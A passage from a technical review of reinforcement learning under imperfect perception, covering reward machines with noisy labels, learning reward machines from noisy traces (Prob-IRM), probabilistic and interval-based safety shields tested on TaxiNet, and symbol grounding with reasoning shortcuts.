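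For each of the three harder tasks, they trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes in which an agent acted at random and the simulator supplied the true labels and machine states. In the driving and kitchen tasks, they kept training these models on new data while the policy learned. In the gold-mining grid, the third method was a hand-written rule that updated the belief only the first time the robot dug in a cell. Each result is an average over eight runs.

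The third method performed about as well in every task as an agent with the true labels. A standard recurrent agent, which received the history but no estimate of the machine's state, made little progress on any of them. The agents behaved as follows:

| Task | Trust each label | Assume independence | Predict from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
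| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Coloured pillars | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The agent reverses through the intersection because its camera faces forwards and can't see the light when it drives backwards. Since the light is red less than half the time, "ran a red light" is then never the most likely label, and the tracked machine never records a violation. The method that assumes independence does well here because it keeps the probability of a violation instead of rounding it down to zero.

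In the kitchen task, the same rounding happens to help. The agent rounds a 1/3 chance that a chore is done to "not done", so it goes in to check. The agent that doesn't round wanders around the foyer while its belief that the chores are done rises towards 1, so it has no reason to open the kitchen door. A designer who tested only one of these tasks could easily pick the wrong method for the other.

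All of these agents received the true rewards during training, including the penalty for running a red light, so they had the information needed to avoid both failures. By Li and colleagues' theorem, the best policy would have ignored the misleading estimates, so both failures came from the learning process. The penalty arrives only when the agent gets home, which probably makes it hard for the agent to connect it with the crossing when the machine's recorded state shows nothing wrong.

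The dependence on true rewards is a serious limit. Li and colleagues' finished agent works without the labelling oracle, but its training still needs one, because somebody has to run the reward machine on the true labels to compute those rewards. Their third method also needs the true machine state at every step of the training episodes. A simulator can provide the rewards and states automatically, but in a real kitchen a person or better sensors would have to supply them. Li and colleagues name training without true rewards as future work.

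The pillar task shows how an agent can compensate for a poor estimate. On 100 test episodes with random actions, only the third method tracked the machine accurately, yet all three agents learned the task. The labels are most uncertain when the car is close to the distance that counts as touching a pillar, and a trained car can drive closer. This works when a clearer view is available and approaching is safe.

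### Learning the machine from unreliable traces

If the agent has to learn the reward machine instead of getting it from the designer, label errors cause a further problem, because the agent learns the machine from labelled traces. Verginis and colleagues use a ten-cell office grid to show that misread labels can leave no reward machine that fits the traces. The detector wrongly labels the cell above the real office as an office too. A robot carrying coffee then produces the same labels whether it moves from that cell into the real office or waits in the cell, but it should earn the reward only if it moves into the real office.

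A learner that insists on explaining every trace will therefore fail or build an ever larger machine to explain sensor errors. Parac and colleagues instead let the learner ignore some traces at a price. Their method, Prob-IRM, works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and its sensors produce a noisy trace, which gives each proposition a probability at each step.
2. The method draws ten ordinary traces from each noisy one by flipping a weighted coin for every proposition. If coffee has a probability of 0.65 at some step, it appears there in about six or seven of the ten. Steps without labels and immediate repeats are dropped.
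3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for the reward machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each trace that the machine classifies wrongly. Traces that appear often carry larger penalties, so a rare sensor error is usually cheaper to ignore than to explain.
4. The agent trains with this machine, using the independent update to track its state.
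5. At the end of each episode, the method compares the tracked belief with what really happened. It learns a new machine if, on average, the old one gave the true outcome a probability below about 0.55. The new machine replaces the old one only if its score is better, and the policy then starts again from scratch.

Label errors create a weakness in the loop. A well-trained agent keeps taking the same route, so traces of other valid routes become rare and start to look like noise. Parac and colleagues therefore add artificial traces generated from the current machine, which made learning substantially faster on one of their hardest tasks.

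Step 5 requires the true outcome of each episode, and the method assumes the agent always knows whether an episode has succeeded, failed or not yet ended. This is a much smaller oracle than a full labelling function. The paper suggests a human supervisor could provide it.

### How much noise the method tolerates

Parac and colleagues describe noise by "sensor confidence", the probability that a reported event really happened, and test values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Because events are rare in these worlds, even a confidence of 0.8 requires an accurate sensor. With coffee in 2 of 108 cells, the sensor needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. The sensor in their worked example, at 99%, is noisier than any in their main experiments.

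Those experiments use three errands on the office grid and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a set order. Usually only the sensor for the first required event is noisy. Prob-IRM learned all six tasks and performed nearly as well as an agent given a correct, hand-written reward machine, although it often took longer to learn. The exception was a four-stop errand, where its performance dropped at a confidence of 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that treats every label as correct did well on the office errands without noise but much worse with noise. A recurrent agent without a reward machine never solved the office errands reliably, even with perfect labels.

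At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on errands with up to three stops, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If each report is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row are right is 0.33, so the learner gets few clean examples of success. Noise also slows the search for a machine. On the errand with four stops, the search took 27% of the total running time on average at a confidence of 0.8, compared with less than 1% without noise.

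Parać and colleagues tested the 2024 version of the method, which worked only on the office grid, with sensor confidence as low as 0.5. It could still learn the coffee errand when one sensor was at 0.5. When all three relevant sensors were at 0.5, training didn't finish within 24 hours, and the team put the practical limit for three noisy sensors at about 0.75.

The most realistic test in the 2026 paper replaces the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 episodes of random movement. The classifiers recognised coffee well but were worse at recognising the office and the decorations that the robot must avoid. Prob-IRM ended only slightly behind the agent with the correct machine, but neither solved the coffee errand reliably, so knowing the exact task was not enough to make up for the bad labels.

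Parac and colleagues also describe two ways their method can learn the wrong machine. If the office can be reached only through the coffee room, every successful trace contains both, and the shortest machine that fits requires only the office. It would then reward a robot that later reached the office without visiting the coffee room. The method can also alternate forever between two machines. Suppose the task is to visit either A or B, and the penalty for an extra rule is larger than the penalty for ignoring the rarer kind of success. The method then learns a machine that accepts only A, switches to one that accepts only B once enough visits to B accumulate, and later switches back. Parac and colleagues consider this alternation unlikely in practice because the number of new traces needed for each switch grows exponentially.

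### When assuming independence is harmless

Prob-IRM uses the update rule that Li and colleagues warn against. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a robot that stays at the coffee cell, gets the same report three times, and raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.96. They reply that the problem had "minimal practical impact" in their experiments, and that the recurrent network of Li and colleagues needs perfect labels during training.

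The reply is reasonable for the simulated sensors, which seem to make a new random error at each step. A cell without coffee would rarely produce two false reports in a row, so a belief of 0.96 would nearly always be justified. But a trained image classifier usually gives the same wrong answer to the same view, so a robot could stand in front of the soup dispenser until repeated false reports of coffee raised its belief high enough.

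Prob-IRM would even reward a robot for waiting for more reports. At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in the belief that the task has succeeded minus the increase in the belief that it has failed, rather than the true reward. Suppose the office sensor is perfect. A robot that arrives there with a belief of 0.65 in "has coffee" receives 0.65, while one that first waits for two more reports receives 0.96. Waiting increases the reward whether or not there is any coffee. Li and colleagues' agents received true rewards, which could correct this kind of error.

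An experiment by Parac and colleagues suggests that the problem isn't negligible. When they made all the sensors in the coffee errand noisy, the agent with the correct machine did worse than the agent that had learned its own. The correct machine moved a little belief towards "finished" at every step, and the episode ended once this belief was high enough, even if the robot had delivered nothing. The learned machine happened to accumulate belief more slowly. Episodes on this grid can last 500 steps, far more than the number of cells, so a robot that hasn't finished has to revisit cells. The update rule counts every visit as a new chance of progress.

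Prob-IRM also assumes that the errors of different sensors at the same step are independent. This suits separate detectors for coffee and mail, but a single camera often supplies every label. Li and colleagues' 2022 paper mentions a car with slush on its lens, which could hide the traffic light and the pedestrian at once. Multiplying the two error rates would then greatly underestimate the chance of misreading both.

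A recurrent network can learn such patterns from data if someone provides the true state of the machine at each step. Prob-IRM needs only one answer at the end of each episode, such as whether the coffee has arrived, which a person in the office can easily give. But that answer isn't enough to tell which of several hundred labels was wrong.

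## Safety guarantees when perception is only statistically known

The braking rule of Hunt and colleagues requires a detector whose error never exceeds a fixed distance, but testing a detector on labelled images only shows how often it made each mistake. A guarantee based on these counts can at best put a lower bound on the probability that the agent stays safe.

### How often a taxiing aircraft misjudges its position

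Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) provide a realistic set of counts in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees of the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into five ranges, from far left to far right, and the angle into three, which gives 15 safe states.

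On 11,108 labelled images, the network chose the correct distance range 62% of the time and the correct angle range 70% of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on the true state. It classified 96% of left headings correctly but only 52% of right headings. When the aircraft was far to the left of the line, the network output "far left" for 101 of 398 images and "centre" for 152.

Dividing each count by the number of images of that state gives an estimate of p(o | s), the probability that the network outputs o in state s. A belief update needs these sensor probabilities. Because o is the network's output rather than the image, estimating them doesn't require a model of how the camera produces an image of the taxiway.

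### Ruling out only what is impossible

The most cautious way to use such a table is to ignore the rates and consider only which readings are possible in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds a shield that tracks every state the agent could be in. After each action, the shield computes all the states the action could have led to, then removes those that could not have produced the new reading. It permits an action only if, whatever the next reading is, the agent can still avoid the unsafe states with certainty.

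Carr and colleagues build a shield without using probabilities. They rely on a theorem that if an agent can certainly stay safe from one belief, it can do so from any other belief with the same set of possible states. When the specification only lists states to avoid, the shield keeps the agent safe even if the model includes transitions that never happen. However, such a shield can block every action. They therefore add a goal to the specification, which keeps the agent out of dead ends but requires an exact list of the possible transitions.

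The shield was tested in six small simulated worlds. Over 5,000 training episodes, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes, and the shielded agent never broke it. Giving the unshielded agent the set of possible states did not make it safe. In one world, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned, which reduced the number of possible states.

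This guarantee is as strong as an ordinary shield's, and it needs no state oracle. But the method works badly when almost any reading can occur in almost any state. Suppose TaxiNet reports "centre, heading straight". According to the counts, the aircraft might be far left and heading left, or far right and heading right. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, only a right turn is safe in the first case and only a left turn in the second. A shield that has only this reading must therefore block all three actions (left, right and straight ahead).

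The counts also don't show which mistakes are impossible. The network never output "right of the line" for the 398 images from the far left. If a shield treats this mistake as impossible, its guarantee fails the first time the mistake occurs, but if it treats every reading as possible in every state, it can never use a reading to rule out a state.

### Weighting each action by its estimated safety

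*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that an action is safe directly from the probabilities of safety-relevant facts. A neural network estimates these, such as 0.8 for an obstacle in front of a car, and a short logic program specifies how facts and actions lead to accidents. In the paper's example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

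The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the safety of that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s).

The shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then divides by the policy's overall probability of a safe step. Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, braking is always safe, and accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, which raises the probability of a safe step from 0.64 to 0.84.

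Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. If q is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the shielded policy's average safety is E[q²]/E[q], which is at least E[q] because variance cannot be negative. However, the theorem sets no minimum level of safety. If every available action has a safety of 0.3, the shield changes nothing and the agent takes one of them. The shield therefore hardly ever leaves the agent without an action, but it doesn't ensure that the action is acceptable. The 0.28 is also only as reliable as the network's obstacle probability of 0.8, and the method doesn't check that obstacles are present in 80% of the cases where the network gives that number.

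In three simulated games with sensors that were over 99% accurate, agents trained with this shield committed 24.5% fewer violations than agents with a shield like Hunt and colleagues', which rejects actions and needs each sensor value rounded to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harms safety, but the advantage was 25.7% with perfect sensors, where there is nothing to round, so most of it must have another cause. Part of it comes from a racing game in which the sensors don't capture the car's momentum. In that game, the shield that rejects actions led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors.

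The logic program can also look several steps ahead. In a version of *Pac-Man*, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%, but with four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also notes that future steps may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

### Sets of states that usually contain the true one

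Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace the network's best guess with a set of guesses. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs labelled images the network has not trained on. Its simplest form has three steps:

1. For each of these calibration images, record the probability that the network gave to the true state.
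2. Find a cutoff that about 95% of the recorded probabilities reach.
3. For a new image, return every state to which the network gives at least that probability.

The set contains the true state with probability at least 95% if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. The method requires no assumption about the kinds of mistakes the network makes. The shield then permits an action only if a shield designed for perfect perception would permit it in every state in the set.

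Unlike Carr and colleagues' shield, this one can leave out states that are possible but unlikely. It also uses only the current image, so even if the last ten images all showed the aircraft on the left, an ambiguous eleventh image still produces a set with states on both sides.

Scarbro and colleagues hoped to prove that each permitted action leaves a safe way to continue with high probability, assuming perfect perception from then on. They left even this limited guarantee to future work. Their calibration images come from an unshielded agent acting at random, which visits different states than a shielded agent does.

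### From labelled images to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine the history of readings with their probabilities and account for those probabilities being estimates. Their shield starts from counts of the network's readings in each state. If n images show state s and the network gives reading o for k of them, the true p(o | s) is probably near k/n, but a finite sample cannot determine it exactly.

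Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the values of p(o | s) that are compatible with the count k. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the value at which k or more such readings would occur with probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer would occur with the same probability. For the 101 correct readings among the 398 images from the far left, the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.30.

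If a mistake never occurred in those 398 images, the upper end solves

(1 − p)³⁹⁸ = 0.025,

which gives p ≈ 0.009. The method therefore doesn't have to choose between calling an unseen mistake impossible and treating it like any other. It treats the mistake as possible but rare.

The guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true values. TaxiNet has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 readings, which makes 256 intervals. To keep the total chance of a miss below 5%, each interval's chance of missing can be only about 0.0002. The upper end of the interval for a mistake never seen in 398 images then rises from 0.009 to about 0.023. Scarbro and Mangal write λ for the probability that all the intervals are right, so λ is 0.95 here.

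### All the beliefs that fit the intervals

With exact sensor probabilities, each reading turns one belief into one new belief. With intervals, many new beliefs are possible, and the shield has to consider all of them. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with a system that has two states and never changes state. At the start, the probability b₁ of state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives reading o, with these probabilities:

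| True state | Interval for reading o | Interval for the other reading | Values of p(o) that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The last column is narrower because the two readings' probabilities must add up to 1. If w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of o in the two states, the new belief in state 1 is

b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂).

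This grows with b₁ and w₁ and shrinks with w₂. Its lowest value therefore comes from b₁ = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

Its highest value comes from b₁ = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2:

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 27/31 ≈ 0.87.

Suppose some action is safe only in state 1. The shield permits an action if it is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks this action, because the probability could be as low as 0.54. A shield that tracked a single belief, using the middle of each range, would compute a probability of 0.40/0.55, or 0.73, and permit the action.

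With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because each reading multiplies the number of corner cases. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. They update these limits with linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. An update has three parts:

- **Movement.** The model of the dynamics gives the probability y of each state after the action. This step is already linear.
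- **Reading.** The update multiplies y by the uncertain probability w of the reading, and a linear program can't contain a product of two unknowns. But if y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives yw ≥ Lw + w⁻y − Lw⁻, a linear limit on the product. Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure.
- **Rescaling.** The new probabilities must add up to 1, which requires a division. A change of variables removes it without changing the answer.

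The resulting limits enclose every belief that fits the intervals, along with some that don't. These extra beliefs can make the shield block a safe action, but they can't make it permit one that fails the test.

### What the guarantee amounts to over many steps

The test "safe in state s" comes from a shield designed for perfect perception. That shield has a set of safe states, and it permits an action only if the next state stays in the set with probability at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The combined guarantee over H steps follows from a short argument:

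1. If the intervals are right, the true belief lies within the limits. A permitted action is therefore one that the perfect-perception shield would permit with probability at least β.
2. Given such an action, the agent stays in the safe set with probability at least γ.
3. Each step therefore preserves safety with probability at least βγ, and H steps in a row do so with probability at least (βγ)^H.

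With probability at least λ over the choice of labelled images, an agent that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions stays there for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H.

For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The theorem would still hold if the aircraft failed in almost two runs out of three. To guarantee safety in 99% of 20-step runs, β would have to be about 0.9995, and few readings from a network like TaxiNet could justify a value that high.

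In simulation with β = 0.95, 66% of the TaxiNet runs avoided failure, more than the guaranteed 36%. The difference is unsurprising, because the proof assumes that every action only just passes the test. The 66% was measured in one simulator and is not guaranteed.

### Failed runs and stuck runs

A shield can prevent every failure by blocking every action, so failures alone don't show whether it is useful. Scarbro and Mangal count a run as failed if it reaches an unsafe state, as stuck if the shield leaves no permitted action, and otherwise as completed. The agent is a deep Q-network that learned each task by trial and error without a shield. The shield then filters its actions. Each figure in the table comes from 200 simulated runs, with readings drawn from probabilities inside the intervals. For each shield, Scarbro and Mangal report the setting that gave the fewest failures:

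| Shield | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Possible states | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |

Carr and colleagues' possible-states shield finds no safe policy on TaxiNet because the possible states require conflicting actions. It blocks almost every run at the first step. The 9% of runs that fail probably do so because of how they began, since a shield that permits no action can't cause an aircraft to leave the taxiway.

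In Obstacle, an agent must cross a 7-by-7 grid without hitting obstacles. The model has 50 states but only three possible readings, so each reading fits many positions. Using interval beliefs instead of a single belief reduces failures from 16% to 5.5%, but it also reduces completed runs from 31.5% to 14%.

On TaxiNet, the advantage of interval beliefs is less certain and depends on the threshold β. With β = 0.90 for both shields, the interval-belief shield fails in 25.5% of runs and completes 53%, while the single-belief shield fails in 36% and completes 63%. With β = 0.95, the failure rates are almost equal, at 34% and 35.5%. A figure based on 200 runs can easily be off by six percentage points, and choosing the best of nine thresholds favours lucky results.

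Scarbro and Mangal also ran TaxiNet tests with intervals of different widths, choosing the sensor probabilities within each interval to cause as many failures as possible. The best interval-belief setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%. The best single-belief setting failed in 29.5% and got stuck in only 0.5%. In that test, the single belief looks like the better choice for an aircraft that has to reach the runway, although it lacks the guarantee.

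The conformal shield's figures don belong in the same table because they come from a separate comparison, which used images from a simulated robot on a taxiway. In that comparison, interval beliefs failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, and a single belief failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. At a 99.5% confidence level, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. Its sets were either too large to permit any action or too small to prevent most failures, probably because it makes no use of earlier images.

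How bad it is to get stuck depends on what the agent can do next. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest taking another reading, stopping or alerting a human operator. An aircraft can stop on a taxiway but not in the air during a landing.

Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled a system that checks the network's internal values for each image and, if the check fails, takes another image, up to ten times. 82% of the images passed the check, and the network was somewhat more accurate on those. Their model treats each attempt as independent, so the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. The chance would be far higher if a single cause, such as a low sun, spoiled all ten images.

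Some of the conflict between staying safe and not getting stuck would remain even with a state oracle, as the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues shows. A fixed threshold makes this conflict worse than necessary because it ignores how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues describe a shield that tracks this risk. It permits risky actions until the run's accumulated risk reaches a set limit, and after that it permits only the safest ones. However, the shield needs to know the true state, and its safety guarantee is weak.

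### When the calculation becomes too slow

Interval beliefs are slow to compute. On TaxiNet, which has only 16 states, each decision takes 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. 83 milliseconds is fast enough for a slow aircraft, but Scarbro and Mangal could not run the method on their two larger tasks, which have 82 and 344 states.

In the task with 82 states, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent doesn't need interval beliefs here because each reading almost identifies the state, and it completes 98.5% of the runs even with the simplest shield.

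In Refuel, a task with 344 states, a vehicle must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. Scarbro and Mangal removed the readings that would reveal a crash or an empty tank, so the agent had to infer the danger from its history. A shield that tracked a single belief with a strict threshold prevented every failure but got stuck in 84% of runs. A shield that used only the latest reading, with β = 0.5, failed in 3% of runs and completed the other 97%. More careful reasoning about perception therefore doesn't always produce a more useful shield.

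Scarbro and Mangal also offer an approximation that needs less computation because it tracks up to 500 sample beliefs instead of bounds that enclose every possible belief. It runs on all four tasks. On TaxiNet, 26.5% of runs failed and 26.5% got stuck, which is close to the full method's results. The safety guarantee doesn't apply, because the samples may miss the worst belief. On Refuel, the approximation got stuck in every run at its safest setting.

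### What the guarantee still takes as given

The intervals replace the state oracle during operation, but labelling the images still requires knowing the true state in each one. This is much easier, because a test aircraft can carry a precise positioning system for a few weeks, and the aircraft in service can then fly without one.

The method also requires exact dynamics. In all four experiments γ is 1, so the perfect-perception shield permits only actions that are certain to stay safe in the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement of exact dynamics by learning the transition probabilities from samples, again with intervals. Its shield limits the probability of a violation over the whole run, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with every step. But the shield takes the true state as input, so it still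 depends on an oracle.

The list of states must also be finite. A real aircraft can be anywhere on the taxiway, but the model has only five positions across the taxiway's width. Scarbro and Mangal point out that existing methods can bound the error this introduces and that such a bound could lower γ, but they leave the details to later work.

Finally, the belief update treats repeated readings as independent evidence. In the two-state example, a second reading of o would raise the lowest possible belief from 0.54 to 0.67, and the shield would then permit the action it had blocked, even if the same patch of glare had caused both readings.

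### A new policy and new weather

Even a carefully assembled set of labelled images can be misleading if the agent later encounters a different mix of images. The mix can change because the agent behaves differently or because the world looks different, and these two changes affect the guarantees differently.

A new policy changes how often the agent visits each state. Suppose 90% of the calibration images for a conformal shield show an aircraft near the centre line, and the shield's prediction sets contain the true state for 99% of these images. The other 10% show an aircraft far from the line, and the sets contain the true state for only 60% of them. Average coverage is 95.1%, which meets a 95% target. If the aircraft spends half its time far from the line under a new policy, average coverage drops to 79.5%, even though the camera, the network and the weather are the same.

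Reinforcement learning constantly causes this kind of shift because each policy update changes where the agent goes. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent and repeating the procedure, but they haven't shown that this restores the guarantee.

Interval beliefs avoid the problem because they keep separate probabilities for each state. An aircraft that spends more time on the far left uses the far-left intervals more often, but they remain valid. This works only if the states are narrow enough. If the network is less accurate at 8 metres from the line than at 6, and both distances count as "far left", a policy that lets the aircraft drift further out changes the error rate within that state.

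New conditions change the error rates. The intervals account for the limited number of images, but those images may all come from similar days. TaxiNet recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.69. If the rate at dusk were 0.5, this interval would be wrong for dusk, and more daytime images would only make it narrower. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed, and call relaxing this assumption "challenging but important".

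*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and estimates a separate error rate for each group. Using a single pooled rate amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark for the whole run. Estimating separate rates requires enough labelled images of each kind, and a shield that used them would need information about the current lighting.

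A designer could instead widen the intervals to cover every condition in the tests. In the two-state example, if bad light could lower the probability of reading o in state 1 from 0.7 to 0.4, the lowest possible belief after the reading would be 0.4, the same as before it. The reading could then no longer help justify any action that is safe only in state 1. The wider intervals would still not cover a condition that none of the images showed, such as snow on the taxiway.

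## Learning what the symbols refer to

Păsăreanu and colleagues could count TaxiNet's mistakes because they had 11,108 images labelled with the aircraft's true position. A household robot may have no such labels. Its designer can write "fetch coffee, then go to the office" as a reward machine in a few minutes, but if nobody has marked which camera images show a coffee machine, the robot has the rule but no labelled examples of what its words refer to.

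The list of propositions stays fixed, and the robot has to ground them by learning which images make each one true.

Feedback on the whole errand gives the learner some clues about what each image shows. If the robot receives the reward at the end of a run, the last image must show an office and an earlier image must show coffee. A run that ends without reward is informative too, because it can't contain coffee followed by an office. Researchers use the term semi-supervised symbol grounding for working out what each image shows from feedback on the whole run.

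### From the reward back to the image

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, turn these clues into a training method. They assume that exactly one symbol holds at each step, with "empty cell" as the symbol for steps where nothing of interest happens. Training on a recorded run has five steps:

1. A neural network takes each image and outputs a probability for every symbol. Its weights are random at first, so these probabilities mean nothing yet.
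2. The task's automaton turns them into a probability for each of its own states, using the update rule that treats labels as independent.
3. Each state of the automaton has a reward attached, so the state probabilities give a probability for each possible reward.
4. The loss is −log of the probability that this calculation gave to the reward the agent really received.
5. The calculation consists of sums and products, so the computer can work out how each weight of the network affects the loss. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and leaves the automaton alone.

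For example, in a run of two images on the coffee errand, the network might give "coffee" a probability of 0.2 in the first image and "office" a probability of 0.3 in the second, so the automaton ends in "finished" with probability 0.06. If the robot received the reward, the loss is −ln 0.06, or about 2.8. Raising either probability reduces the loss, so training raises both. When they reach 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of ending in "finished" is 0.3 and the loss is about 1.2.

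The agent learns its policy at the same time. It receives the image and the automaton's state probabilities as input. The classifier retrains every 120 episodes on the runs collected so far. The update rule in step 2 misled the gold-mining robot, but it does little harm once the classifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Umili and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in a small grid inspired by *Minecraft*, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent received either its coordinates or a 64×64-pixel image. Agents that had to learn the grounding earned nearly as much reward as agents with the true labelling function, especially when they received coordinates. Recurrent agents without an automaton generally did much worse.

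However, the reward in these experiments was unusually informative. Umili and colleagues found that the classifier learns very little from a reward for finishing the task. If the task is to visit three items in any order, the classifier can learn from that reward only that the last image contained one of the three. They therefore based the reward on how far the automaton is from its goal, so the reward changes whenever the agent reaches a new item. As with the gold-mining robot, the simulator computes this reward from the true labels, so training still depends on those labels at every step.

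### A classifier with two symbols swapped

A classifier can predict every reward correctly and still have the symbols wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the classifier labels every pickaxe "door" and every door "pickaxe". The table compares the true reward for finishing with the reward that the automaton predicts from these labels, for two tasks:

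| What the agent reaches | What the classifier outputs | Visit both, in any order: true / predicted | Pickaxe before door: true / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe only | door | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Pickaxe, then door | door, pickaxe | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Door, then pickaxe | pickaxe, door | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

For "visit both", the predictions made with the swapped labels are right in every row, so training on more runs would not correct the labels. For "pickaxe before door", the predictions are wrong in the second and third rows, so the loss pushes the classifier towards the right labels.

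Some shortcuts depend on the data instead of the formula. If every successful run on the coffee errand happens to pass the coffee machine and then the mail room, a classifier that labels the mail room "coffee" predicts all the rewards. A single run that goes from the mail room to the office without passing the coffee machine would reveal the error. More varied exploration can therefore remove this shortcut, but not the swap in "visit both".

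### Counting the shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili and colleagues define an unremovable reasoning shortcut as a renaming of the symbols that leaves the automaton's output unchanged on every possible sequence. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings, because two symbols may receive the same new name. The counts below include the correct naming:

| Task, with symbols a to e | Renamings that always fit | Where they come from |
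|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 54 | a and b can swap; c, d and e can take any of each other's names |
| a before b | 27 | c, d and e can take any of each other's names |
| Visit a, b and c | 24 | a, b and c can trade places in 6 ways; d and e are free in 4 |
| Visit a and b, never c | 8 | a and b can swap; d and e are free in 4 ways |
| a before b, never c or d | 4 | c and d can each take either name |

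The task "a before b" fully determines what a and b mean, and all 27 of its renamings involve only symbols it doesn't use. In the last row, the two hazards are interchangeable. An agent that must avoid both lava and holes gets the same penalty for either, so it cannot learn which is which.

It is impossible to check every sequence, because there are infinitely many. The algorithm of Umili and colleagues starts with all 3,125 renamings and all sequences of one symbol. It discards any renaming that changes the output, makes the sequences one symbol longer and tests again. A renaming that fails on a short sequence also fails on every longer sequence that begins the same way, so the algorithm never has to retest a discarded renaming. It stops extending a sequence when the automaton has reached a state it can't leave, both with and without the renaming, or when the extra symbol doesn't change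 the state in either case. For "visit a and b", the algorithm took 0.2 seconds, compared with 270 seconds for testing each renaming by brute force.

A designer can run this check before training and rewrite the task if two important symbols are interchangeable. But the algorithm begins by listing every renaming, and the number of renamings grows very fast. Ten symbols have ten billion. The list also leaves out some wrong groundings, because a renaming changes the label of every gem in the same way. A network could label some gems "lava" and others "empty cell", and that error would also go undetected under the task "pickaxe before door".

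### Reusing a learned symbol in a safety rule

None of these shortcuts reduces the agent's reward on its own task. They become a problem when someone assumes that a symbol named "lava" refers to lava.

Suppose a team trains a classifier on "pickaxe before door" and it predicts every reward. The team then uses the same classifier in a shield with the rule "never step on lava". Of the 27 renamings that fit the training task, 18 label lava as "gem" or "empty cell". With any of those 18, the shield would permit every step onto lava. The proof behind the shield would still be valid, and the classifier would still predict every reward in the training task.

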